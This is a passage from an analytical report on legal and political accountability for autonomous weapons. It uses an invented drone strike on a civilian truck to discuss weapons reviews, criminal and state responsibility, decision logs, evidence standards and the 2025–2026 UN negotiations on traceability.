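|---|---|---|
| Does any rule ban this type of weapon, or does it cause unnecessary suffering? | Specification of the warhead and data on the injuries it causes | Nothing unusual, if the warhead is an ordinary explosive |
| Can a user direct it at a specific military objective? | Description of the training data, and error rates for each condition and version | No attacks on 300 trucks seen through a clean lens, but only 15 trials with a fogged one |
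| Can a user limit its effects? | Limits on area and time, means of recall, and behaviour without a link | It stays inside its area but keeps attacking after it loses the link |
| Which uses need restrictions? | Failed requirements and conditions that testers did not try | The fogging warning never changed the combined score |
| Could investigators reconstruct an attack? | Tests of the recorder and a trial replay | The log does not show whether the policy received the warning |

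The law sets no error rate above which a weapon counts as indiscriminate. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin discuss in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time would be indiscriminate, and conclude that reviewers probably have to decide case by case, by comparison with similar weapons. A single average error rate is therefore of little use to a lawyer, who needs the rate for each condition in which the army expects to fight.

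Reviewers need a good grasp of how the weapon works, though they don't have to be engineers. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a neural network's good test results "may be more luck than judgement". In his view, technical experts have to satisfy reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, reviewers may have to impose strict conditions or refuse approval.

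Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer can approve it with a checklist for commanders. For the drone, a suitable condition would be "no attacks after a fogging warning", preferably written into the behaviour policy so that enforcing it does not depend on an operator.

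### When an update reopens the review

*The weapon that changes after you field it*, an article by Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, notes that weapons reviews used to have a clear endpoint because the rifle or shell that lawyers assessed was the one that went to war. If engineers retrain a drone's neural network every few weeks, its review has no such endpoint.

Lawyers disagree about how often to repeat the review. Buchan argues that Article 36 requires a new one only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but modifying defensive cyber software to attack enemy networks would. Australian guidance extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their life, including their time in service.

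Retraining is difficult to classify under either approach. At a symposium in May 2025, military lawyers and engineers discussed an enemy who puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. A software update could correct this within hours. Under US Army rules, the legal opinion on a weapon becomes invalid if soldiers substantially change the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The update doesn't change the intended use, since the targets are still tanks. But the retrained network might score a civilian truck carrying tyres as a likely tank, so it has to be tested to find out whether the effects have changed.

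An army can make this decision easier by listing in advance the changes that reopen a review. For the drone, the list might include any change to the 0.75 threshold or the higher-score rule, and any retrained network that raises the score of a civilian vehicle in the stored test encounters above the threshold. Replaying those encounters would give the lawyer a short list of changed scores.

In *Winning by the Rules*, published by the defence outlet War on the Rocks in September 2026, Wood and Hamilton point out that the tests a review requires can take longer than a company needs to develop the next version. If engineers retrain a model every two weeks and a review takes six, three newer versions exist by the time the lawyers approve the first. If the lawyers find a defect this late, the company also has to rework everything built on top of it.

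Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, which could consult them at their own discretion. Review would then run alongside development instead of starting at the end. Wood and Hamilton expect this to help with all three American checks on autonomous weapons: the legal review, the separate policy approval specific to such weapons, and testing. The three checks draw on much of the same evidence.

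The proposal should catch some problems early. A lawyer who saw the first draft of the higher-score rule could have asked what happens when one sensor is faulty, before any training or testing relied on the rule. But an adviser who helped shape a rule may be reluctant to condemn it later, and a company can leave the adviser out of an awkward meeting. A different lawyer should therefore give the final approval, and the development record should include the advice and the company's response.

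In the Lieber Institute article on field updates, two US Army lawyers suggest moving some reviews closer to the front. Headquarters would review the basic weapon, and lawyers in the theatre of war would check modifications to it. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers would always have the technical knowledge for this. They could reasonably approve changes within limits testers have already examined, such as a threshold between 0.75 and 0.85, and send any others to headquarters.

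### Four forms of responsibility

After an attack, more than one party may have to answer for it, under different rules and on different evidence.

| Form | Who answers | What the accuser or claimant must prove | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Conduct attributable to the state that breaches an international obligation | Weapons review, test reports, orders, precautions taken and event log |
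| Individual criminal responsibility | A person | Conduct that amounts to a war crime, with the required intent or knowledge | Approvals, settings, and the messages and reports that the person received |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Crimes by subordinates under the superior's effective control, which the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Chain of command, earlier incident reports and the superior's response |
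| Manufacturer's liability | A company | Usually a defect, harm, and a causal connection between them | Specification, development and test records, warnings to the buyer and configuration record |

State responsibility is the broadest kind, covering omissions as well as acts, and breaches during development as well as in combat. It has no general requirement of fault, although a particular rule may require it. Soldiers' conduct is simple to attribute to the state because they are part of it. A private software engineer's conduct is attributable only in certain cases, such as when the engineer worked under the state's instructions, direction or control. But if the state failed to review what the engineer built, that failure is the state's own breach.

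It is harder to decide whether the attack on the truck breached IHL. IHL prohibits making civilians "the object of attack", and some lawyers read this as covering only deliberate attacks. Bo and colleagues quote the United States as saying that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm caused by their autonomous weapons, even when the cause is a malfunction.

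A lawyer for the truck driver's country might therefore rely on a different rule, which requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The hazard log would be strong evidence here, because it shows that the army knew the fogging warning had no effect on the policy and released the drone anyway. The army could reply that it relied on operators to recall drones with fogged lenses, and the lawyers would argue about whether that was enough. If the state was in breach, it would owe reparation and, where circumstances required, assurances that such an attack would not happen again.

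### Showing what a person knew

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. A person with direct intent wants the forbidden result, and a person with indirect intent is practically certain it will follow. A reckless person foresees a risk and takes it without justification, and a negligent one fails to foresee a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

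The main treaties set different tests for when an unlawful attack is a war crime. Under Additional Protocol I, it is one if someone commits it "wilfully" and it kills or injures civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several international judgments interpret "wilfully" to include recklessness, though some lawyers dispute this. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent but does not require that anyone be hurt. Many scholars conclude that its intent requirement excludes recklessness.

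Massingham and McKenzie, in *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*, take that stricter view of the ICC. A prosecutor there would have to show that the accused either intended the unlawful result or was "virtually certain" that it would occur. This is difficult with a weapon that chooses its own targets, because the user may not know whom it will attack. They propose using the weapons review and test results as evidence. If a report describes how the weapon behaves and the army records who received the report, investigators can establish what information a user had. Massingham and McKenzie add that the same evidence may show that the user acted lawfully.

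Suppose the officer who approved the 0.75 threshold had the full test report, with its 300 successful trials, its 15 inconclusive ones in fog and the failed requirement on fogging warnings. The officer knew of a risk but was far from certain that the drone would attack a civilian truck, so the ICC would probably have no case. A court that accepts recklessness would ask whether taking the risk was justified, and whether the officer had any say in whether the drone flew in fog. If the approval read "clear weather only" and the unit ignored this, the record protects the officer. If the officer received only a summary that left out the fog results, investigators should find out who wrote it.

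A prosecutor might use a drone's error rate to argue that a wrongful attack was certain to happen. This argument is much stronger if the rate is high and the mission specific. A commander who knows that a drone attacks nine out of ten civilian trucks, and sends it to a road full of them, can hardly claim not to have expected it to attack civilians. The argument is weaker when the rate is low and certainty comes from the size of the fleet. If each drone attacks 1% of the civilian trucks it meets and the fleet meets 1,000 of them, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is above 99.99%. But convicting on that basis would make a criminal of almost anyone who fields a weapon with a known error rate, and the crime concerns an attack directed at civilians, not the expected failures of a fleet.

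The result for the commander who loaded the nine-hour-old no-strike list depends on what headquarters had sent and what the commander did with it. In the table's hypothetical case, a newer list protected an aid convoy that included the truck.

| What the records and witnesses establish | State of mind | War crime under Additional Protocol I? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
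| No message about the newer list reached the unit | Probably no fault | No | No |
| A message arrived, and the commander carelessly left it unread | Negligence | No | No |
| The commander read it, knew the convoy might cross the area and took the risk | Recklessness | Probably, on the ICRC's reading | Probably not |
| The commander was practically certain that the drone would attack the convoy | Indirect intent | Yes | Yes |
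| The commander used the old list so that the drone would attack the convoy | Direct intent | Yes | Yes |

The drone's own log would be identical in all five cases. Investigators would have to tell them apart using messages, witness statements and headquarters' history of its lists. A record that the commander opened a message at 13:40 does not prove that the commander read the line about the convoy, so investigators also need to know how the screen displayed the message.

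The 12-hour limit would help the commander in the first two cases. Bo and colleagues note that users may assume that those who developed and tested a weapon acted in good faith, and a commander who obeys an approved limit has some reason to think the list is recent enough. If the commander ignored a limit in the weapon's manual, a prosecutor could use that as evidence of knowledge or intent. Some states also treat negligence as a disciplinary matter or as a crime under national law.

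### Superiors and manufacturers

Command responsibility requires less knowledge. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander may be guilty of failing to stop crimes that the commander "should have known" about. Some lawyers therefore see command responsibility as a way to hold somebody responsible when nobody can prove intent.

Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate commits a crime. Some scholars compare an autonomous weapon under a commander's control to a soldier, but others reply, more convincingly, that a machine cannot have criminal intent or be punished. Their reply also fits the principle, agreed by government experts at the United Nations, that nobody should treat these weapons as if they were human. If no person committed a crime when the drone attacked the truck, the superior cannot be held responsible on this basis.

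The doctrine still matters when a person misuses the weapon. Suppose an operator deliberately sends drones against aid trucks three times, and the brigade commander receives a report after the first. The date of that report and the commander's response to it could decide the case. If the report went to an inbox that nobody checked, the court would have to consider whether the commander should have had a better system.

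Engineers can in principle be guilty of assisting a war crime, but the Rome Statute requires that they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Bo and colleagues expect that purpose to be hard to prove, and add that work finished before a war began may be too remote from the conflict to count. An engineer who updates target types during the war, at the request of the unit using them, is easier to connect to an attack.

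Companies are more likely to face claims for compensation, which Bo and colleagues leave out of their study. American law gives arms makers strong protection against such claims. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter's escape hatch, a military contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not.

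Each part of that defence depends on a record. If the army's specification required the higher-score rule and the company had reported the fog problem, the company is probably safe. If the army asked only for "reliable recognition" and the company chose the rule itself, the defence is weaker. But the claim might fail whatever the records show. After USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, relatives of the passengers sued the makers of the ship's Aegis system, and in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed their case because the harm arose from combat.

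### The SIPRI study's case for decision logs

The study by Bo and colleagues is the most complete account of how these rules apply to autonomous weapons. They wrote it for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) after a year of research that included a workshop with legal experts and interviews with officials and scholars. Participants spoke on condition of anonymity, so readers cannot tell which states held some of the views it reports.

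The study gives four reasons why tracing a violation to a person or state is difficult. States disagree about what IHL requires of people who use these weapons. Unpredictable weapon behaviour revives old disputes about recklessness and accidents. Many people contribute to each attack, often long before it happens. Opaque software can hide why a weapon acted, although digital logs may give investigators better evidence than they have now.

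The study makes three recommendations. States should clarify what IHL requires and who must do it, share their national practices for complying with the law and investigating violations, and set concrete limits and requirements for the weapons. Under the second recommendation, states could create "decision logs" that record who took which decision, when and where. The study also suggests that lawyers assess how opaque a weapon is during the weapons review. It concludes that if a weapon prevents a state from investigating effectively, it would probably conflict with the state's legal duties, and states should not develop or use it.

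Decision logs would take little work to keep. For the threshold, an entry might name the officer, give the date and the version of the test report, and add: "Chose 0.75 over 0.85 because the higher value missed too many armoured vehicles in tests." A lawyer could then judge the decision on what the officer knew at the time, instead of relying on what the officer remembers years later, with a strong reason to remember it favourably. People may write such entries with a future court in mind, so investigators should compare them with emails and drafts from the same period.

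### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that no record can settle who is responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered future weapons that learn from experience and choose targets in ways nobody can predict. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the weapon might make mistakes, and that they could not foresee its later choices. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who could not foresee or control those choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Others have called this absence of anyone to blame a "responsibility gap".

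The usual reply is that people make decisions throughout a weapon's life, and that good records can show who made them. Britain told UN experts in 2018 that there should be an auditable trail of the decision makers behind any weapon, and that automatic recording might improve accountability. Some of the officials Bo and colleagues consulted went further, arguing that a weapon programmed to attack under certain conditions carries out its users' intent, which makes the link between decision and result easier to prove.

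The reply works well when the gap arises because the army cannot establish who chose the higher-score rule, since a decision log would record who did. Sparrow's argument also applies less directly to a drone with a fixed rule and a network that stops learning before launch, because testers can measure the drone's errors in advance.

But a perfect log may show that nobody had the required intent. Suppose investigators can reconstruct every decision behind the attack on the truck. An engineer built a fogging detector that works 90% of the time. A tester reported too few trials in fog. An officer approved the threshold for a sound military reason, a commander loaded a list that was within its limit, and an operator hesitated for six minutes over a warning that is often false. The log leaves no doubt about what each of them did, but none of them wanted or expected to harm a civilian, and each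 could use the log in their defence.

Soldiers can kill someone by mistake without any individual being culpable, even when no autonomous weapon is involved. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made an honest mistake, and American investigators did not find them negligent. It would be odd to call every such death a responsibility gap. Autonomous weapons differ because an army can measure and accept a weapon's error rate in advance, then field many copies with that same rate. That is a good reason to hold the state responsible as an institution, even if no individual deserves prison.

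State responsibility could do this if governments agreed on how much care the law demands, but they do not. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, went further in *War Torts* (2022), proposing that states pay for civilian harm they cause in war whether or not they broke the law. The truck driver's family would then need to prove little more than that the drone killed him. Sparrow could still object that a payment from the state does not make any person answer for the death, and no audit record can settle that disagreement.

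### Swarms

Responsibility is harder to trace when several drones decide together. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), by Burak Oktenli, argues that the rule for combining the drones' readings determines where investigators can find a human decision. Engineers and commanders choose that rule long before the swarm flies.

Oktenli describes three patterns of drone coordination. In the first, a small group attacks only if every drone's own threshold is met. In the second, a large operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, so no single drone's record shows whether the whole operation was lawful. In the third, one drone leads and the others follow, so the decision is easy to locate, but any error the leader makes passes to the others.

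The next table adapts these patterns to three drones that see the same truck and score it 0.81, 0.78 and 0.42 against a threshold of 0.75.

| Rule | Result | Human choice that decided it |
|---|---|---|
| All three must reach the threshold | No attack | Requiring all three to agree |
| Two of three must reach it | Attack | Accepting two instead of three |
| The leader decides | Attack if either of the first two drones leads, but not if the third does | How the swarm selects its leader |

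Under the last rule, whether the truck is attacked might depend on which drone had the fullest battery when the previous leader crashed. A log of the leader's score alone would not show this. The record must also include the combination rule, every drone's score, the messages between them, and each change of leader with its reason. Each drone should store the others' scores as well as its own, because some drones may not return.

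According to the Lieber Institute article, responsibility is relatively easy to trace when every drone must agree, because the human confirmations are explicit and recorded. That is true if a pilot confirms each target. But if software checks the thresholds, three agreeing drones produce three scores and no human confirmation, so lawyers must trace responsibility to whoever approved the rule.

Oktenli recommends including the combination rule in the weapons review, so that reviewers can identify where a human judgement lies in each mode of operation. He also warns that, over weeks, an enemy could gradually distort the information a swarm shares without making its logs inconsistent. Lawyers therefore need evidence from outside the swarm, such as photographs from another aircraft, before they treat agreement between drones as proof of what was there.

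### The duty to investigate

States must look into suspected war crimes. The Geneva Conventions require them to search for anyone alleged to have committed grave breaches (the most serious violations), regardless of nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another state for trial. States must also suppress lesser violations, which they can do through discipline or new rules as well as trials.

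The Conventions do not explain how to investigate. Bo and colleagues cite widely accepted principles that an investigation should be independent, effective, prompt and impartial, but each state decides what these mean in practice. They also report criticism that military investigators often lack recordings, trust military sources more than civilian ones, and treat each incident separately, so they miss patterns.

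An investigation usually starts when a soldier, a civilian or an aid group reports that something went wrong. After the drone lost its link, nobody in the unit could see what it attacked, and civilians on the ground might not know whose drone it was. An army that waits for a complaint might never learn about the truck. It should therefore routinely assess every autonomous attack, at least by comparing the log with pictures of the result, and pass suspicious cases to investigators.

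Most of these cases will probably not involve a deliberate crime. Bo and colleagues therefore stress administrative investigations, which can examine failures spread across many people, and safety investigations, which examine the technology. In the truck case, a criminal inquiry might end as soon as it found no intent, while an administrative inquiry could continue and investigate why the army released a drone that had failed a test. Neither inquiry can normally use statements protected by safety privilege.

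Outside investigators face a bigger obstacle because they usually depend on the state to share its records. The UN Security Council can compel the state to share them, but any permanent member can veto such a decision. States that buy or sell autonomous weapons could agree in advance which parts of a record an outside inquiry would receive.

### What makes a digital record usable in court

A court has to decide whether a record is relevant, whether it is genuine, and how far to trust it. The rules for this vary between countries. The ICC's rules are flexible, and its judges weigh the value of a piece of evidence against any unfairness it might cause to the trial.

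Hashes and a documented chain of custody help prove that a log is genuine. Since 2017, US federal courts have allowed a qualified person to certify a digital copy in writing, typically by comparing hashes, so that a technician does not have to testify about it at trial. The other side must receive notice and can challenge the certificate.

A genuine record can still be wrong. In criminal cases, English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Hundreds of people who ran local post offices were convicted in cases that relied on data from Horizon, a faulty accounting system, and the defendants could rarely get the information they needed to challenge it. A court that examines a drone's log should also receive the recorder's test results, a list of its known faults and a comparison of its clock with other clocks. The defence needs to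 know, for example, if testers once found that the recorder logged turns three seconds late.

Both sides also need to be able to use the record. If only the manufacturer can decode the log, the defence cannot check the prosecution's interpretation. Both sides must also be able to check a replay, because it is an experiment and not a recording of what happened. An expert who tells a court that the weapon would not have attacked the truck under the average rule should disclose the software version, the inputs and every assumption, so that another expert can repeat the test. If the software is secret, a court might appoint an expert with security clearance to repeat it under supervision.

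A gap in a weapon's log may help an officer on trial but weaken the case of the officer's state in a dispute with another state. In a criminal trial, three missing minutes may create a reasonable doubt. In a dispute between states, the gap may count against the side that controlled the evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), about British warships damaged by mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference because Albania had exclusive control of the territory where direct proof might lie. A state whose citizens die in an attack by an autonomous weapon could make a similar argument about a log that only the attacker holds.

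## Answering to parliaments, other states and the public: what policy makers need

A minister may have to explain the destroyed truck to parliament within days, while a court may take years to judge an attack. Policy makers have to show that the armed forces followed the rules, say who will answer if they did not, and decide whether the weapon stays in service. Parliament and the public will never see most of the records, so policy makers need short statements that somebody with access can check against them. They rarely need the images or the 18,000 entries in the drone's event log.

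### What a minister could publish about the truck

Some statements can be supported by the records and still mislead. A minister could correctly tell parliament that the drone stayed within every approved limit, and most listeners would conclude that the drone was safe and the attack was bad luck. The minister could also say that an operator supervised the mission, but that is true only of the first 18 minutes, and the drone attacked in minute 21.

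The statements below would give a fairer picture.

| Statement | Records that support it | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| One of our drones destroyed a civilian truck while searching for armoured vehicles | Event log, images and a report from the ground | The exact position, while troops are nearby |
| It had lost contact with its operator three minutes earlier | Link status from the drone and the ground station | Frequencies, and what broke the link |
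| It had reported a fogged lens, but the warning did not affect its decision | Warnings, scores and replay | The scores, the threshold and the rule that combined them |
| Tests had shown this weakness before the drone entered service | Test report and hazard log | The other test results |
| Its no-strike list was nine hours old, and we don't yet know whether a newer one would have protected the truck | The list on board and headquarters' dated history | The places on the list |
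| We have stopped using these drones in damp weather | The order, and confirmation from each unit | Which units have the drones |

A ministry will be tempted to classify the fourth statement because it is the most embarrassing. Publishing the last one, however, would do military harm, because an enemy would learn to move its tanks on damp days. The minister could announce that the army has restricted the drone but explain why only to a parliamentary committee that meets in private.

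Someone outside the ministry, such as an auditor with security clearance who reports to parliament, should check the statements. The auditor must check whether the records support each sentence and whether they contain anything that would change a reader's opinion. The claim about approved limits passes the first check but fails the second. For the second check, the auditor needs the whole record, not just the entries the ministry selected. The ministry can publish a hash of the full file with its statement, so nobody can later replace the file unnoticed.

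Early statements should also make clear what is still uncertain. The first report from USS Vincennes wrongly described the airliner as descending, and anyone who repeated it to the public was wrong too. A claim that a record does not exist needs the same care. The Dutch defence ministry told the Hawija inquiry that the air force had overwritten a video, but staff later found it in an archive. It would have been safer to list where staff had looked.

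The minister must also say who will answer for the attack, without prejudging any trial. While inquiries continue, the minister need only name the investigating body and the office that released the drone despite the failed test. The minister still answers to parliament for the whole programme, even if no individual turns out to be guilty.

### Deciding whether to suspend the weapon

Suppose the drones have made 600 attacks, and reviewers have compared 150 of them, chosen at random, with evidence from the ground. They found one wrongful attack, the one on the truck. If officials tell the minister only that one of the 600 attacks was wrongful, the error rate will seem to be 0.17%. But one error in 150 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3.1%, or 19 of the 600. The minister should therefore ask how many attacks reviewers have checked, as well as how many were wrongful.

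A government can decide before the weapon enters service which events will suspend its use. These might include a second wrongful attack by the same configuration, or an attack whose record is missing for no good reason. The government should also set the conditions for resuming use, such as a successful retest and proof that every drone has the corrected software. After an attack, ministers who have defended the programme for years may find reasons to continue. If they override a condition, the record should include their decision and reasons, along with those of the officers and engineers.

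### American and NATO rules

Three official texts come close to requiring these records. The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, one of which is that AI should be "traceable". The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires AI in such weapons to follow those principles. NATO adopted a principle of "explainability and traceability" in October 2021.

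| Rule | Operative words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle | "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation" | Policy since 2020, applied to weapons through the directive |
| Directive 3000.09 | Technologies and data sources "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | Wood and Hamilton still listed the special policy approval for autonomous weapons among American checks in September 2026 |
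| NATO principle | "appropriately understandable and transparent, including through the use of review methodologies, sources, and procedures" | Kept in NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 |

The American principle mostly covers how people build a system. For the drone, it would cover the origin of the training images and the documents behind the higher-score rule. NATO's wording is looser, and leaves the checking to NATO, its members or both. None of the three requires a supplier to store the scores at minute 21, or specifies how many years an army must keep them. A drone with excellent design documents and no flight recorder could arguably comply. Britain's JSP 936 is more detailed, but it too is an internal ministry instruction.

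The phrase "relevant personnel" covers testers, operators and commanders but not parliaments or victims, so legislators have to create their own access. In December 2024, for example, Congress passed a law that requires the Pentagon to report regularly, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the directive, senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before it reaches troops, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. A legislator could reasonably ask for the number of waivers and the reason for each.

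*Regulating lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Christie, Ertan, Adomaitis and colleagues, 2023) examines the American and NATO principles together. It treats explainability and traceability as closely related and proposes acceptable limits to the scope of both.

The drone example shows why some limit is necessary. If either principle required an explanation of every value in the drone's camera network, armies would have to give up neural networks or, more likely, ignore the principle. An explanation during the attack would also be useless, since the operator had no link to the drone.

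But a vague limit, such as "where feasible", would let a supplier omit anything expensive. The contract should name the exception and what replaces it. For example, it could excuse the supplier from explaining individual values in the network but require the exact image, the model version, the scores and the error rates for each condition. The exception should not cover the higher-score rule, which a person wrote and can explain.

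### The UN experts' text

States have to agree on rules that apply across borders. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on "elements" of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The table shows what three of the group's drafts contained that could help anyone who wants records.

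| Draft | Investigations | Properties of the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | States "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on possible violations | Neither "traceable" nor "explainable" |
| 7 July 2026 | Similar duty | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
| 3 September 2026 | Internal mechanisms, without the words on investigation, reporting and action | "Explainable" gone, the other three kept |

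The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), left each state to investigate its own attacks but did not mention logs, without which a state can hardly investigate the drone's attack. The July draft partly filled this gap by adding traceability, as ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows. The ICRC wanted to keep all four properties because it considered them part of implementing the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked delegates to keep them.

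Delegates did not agree on what "traceable" meant. According to the automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which are not official records, Britain understood the term as the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs. It said the term was generally not about tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Since its reading was close to explainability, Britain suggested using only "explainable". The chair's next draft instead dropped "explainable" and kept "traceable".

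In the debate on that draft, recorded in a second United Nations transcript, states disagreed over the word "traceable". Israel objected that it set no precise standard and had no clear connection to humanitarian law. The United States preferred to delete the subparagraph, but was willing to work on the concepts if the text tied them to compliance with that law. Pakistan replied that it could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without traceability, and Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru also wanted to keep the provision. Chile, Peru and others regretted that the draft had dropped explainability.

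Israel had a point about precision, because a state could satisfy Britain's reading and still fail Pakistan's. Britain's reading would require the army to reconstruct how the drone's software reached its decision, and Pakistan's would also require it to find out who chose the higher-score rule. A speaker from Nottingham University offered a definition that would have settled part of this: "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors". It clearly covers the drone's images and scores, but not the name of the person who chose the rule.

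Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security made the most practical proposal. They suggested adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations, saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, good enough to review how the weapon functioned. This would have preserved the substance of traceability even if delegates rejected the word. Armies would also have known what to do, but not how long to keep the logs or who could read them.

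States also argued about how strongly to word the paragraph on investigations. Panama wanted to keep "must". The United States, supported by Britain and South Korea, preferred "need to" because it reserved "must" for existing legal duties and did not consider this one. Russia proposed that states "are encouraged to" have such mechanisms. Britain also pointed out that, after the latest cuts, the sentence no longer made clear what the mechanisms were for.

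The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. It is unclear from the previous day's debate whether the word "traceable" stayed in the text, because the chair had set that paragraph aside for more work. The text was still changing on the last day. Turkey referred to the paragraph on legal reviews as number 37 in a United Nations transcript from a few hours before adoption, but it had been number 38 the day before.

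When the chair later presented the result to a preparatory meeting, he described measures on responsibility and accountability and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, but he did not mention traceability. At the same meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. A minister who wants to tell parliament that states agreed on traceable weapons should therefore quote the final report, not a draft or transcript.

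Whatever its exact wording, the report does not require states to show records to anyone abroad. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that nobody should read them as requiring states to share source code or training data.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties, meeting in Geneva, agreed early on Saturday 21 November to continue the experts' work for two more years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). A group of experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

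| Party | Binding rules | Records and investigations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | Would delete the "traceable" provision or tie it to humanitarian law |
| Russia | Opposed; considers existing law sufficient | Would only encourage internal mechanisms, and leave methods of human control to each state |
| Treaty supporters | In favour, with prohibitions and restrictions | Many wanted to keep "traceable" |
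| Red Cross | In favour, with a ban on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people | Wanted weapons to be both traceable and explainable |

The opponents are few but powerful. In October a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The five were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to an article on allAfrica. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, had formally proposed negotiations, but this support was not enough under the consensus rule.

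The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (Anews quotes both). Treaty supporters have reason to doubt that two more years will change the opponents' minds, but for the first time the group has the task of producing an instrument.

What armies must record would depend partly on what a future treaty says. The Red Cross proposes to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and children in the afternoon. The mission in the invented incident would have complied with this limit, because the army sent the drone to attack armoured vehicles. To show this, the army would need a record of the target type that staff entered. It would still need the scores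 to explain why the drone hit a truck.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, raises a more basic objection in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon that people do not meaningfully control. Good records do not resolve this objection. The drone's log shows that nobody could have stopped it after minute 18, which is a reason to change the drone.

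### What wreckage showed in Zaporizhzhia

Other states and the public often have to judge an attack without any record from the attacker. Public information does not always show how much people were involved, as Anews points out. The best example so far is the Russian drone attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where investigators inferred from wreckage that the drone had picked its own target. The strength of their evidence varies a lot.

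| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas for remote control | Nobody steered the drone at the end | A pre-programmed route to a fixed point |
| A small Nvidia computer on board | The drone could analyse images in flight | Software that used the camera only to navigate |
| Stored images of terrain | It found its way by comparing pictures | These have no bearing on how it chose a target |
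| Code trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks | This type of drone could choose a target | The code may come from another drone, or operators may have switched the function off |
| A steep dive towards the petrol station | It was aiming at something there | Fixed coordinates |

Only the code is direct evidence of autonomous targeting. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* makes the same point about the antennas, and adds that the two intact drones reporters saw came from earlier attacks. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes an analysis of debris from this strike and others in the region, so that evidence also comes from more than one drone. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the Nvidia computer the best evidence that Russia was experimenting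 with autonomous AI. She was more careful about the deaths, saying they would be the first documented case of their kind if the findings were confirmed.

There is therefore good evidence that Russia was using drones that could select targets, and one of them probably killed these three people. We can only guess what it was aiming at, because it hit a building first. Many outlets, including The Insider, carried the story, but they repeated a single New York Times investigation, so they don't independently confirm it.

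A flight log and the launch settings could have settled most of this. A minister who raises such a case abroad should keep the three claims apart, because an opponent who disproves the weakest will use that to dismiss the other two.

### Access for humanitarian bodies and victims

Humanitarian organisations want to know whether an attack was part of a pattern. A single wrecked truck may be an accident, but ten in the same valley suggest a fault or a policy. An army could show selected records in confidence to the Red Cross, which is used to private talks with warring parties. This would protect the army's secrets and might lead it to correct the weapon sooner. But the public would learn nothing, and if the army left the weapon uncorrected, the Red Cross would have to choose between staying silent and losing its access.

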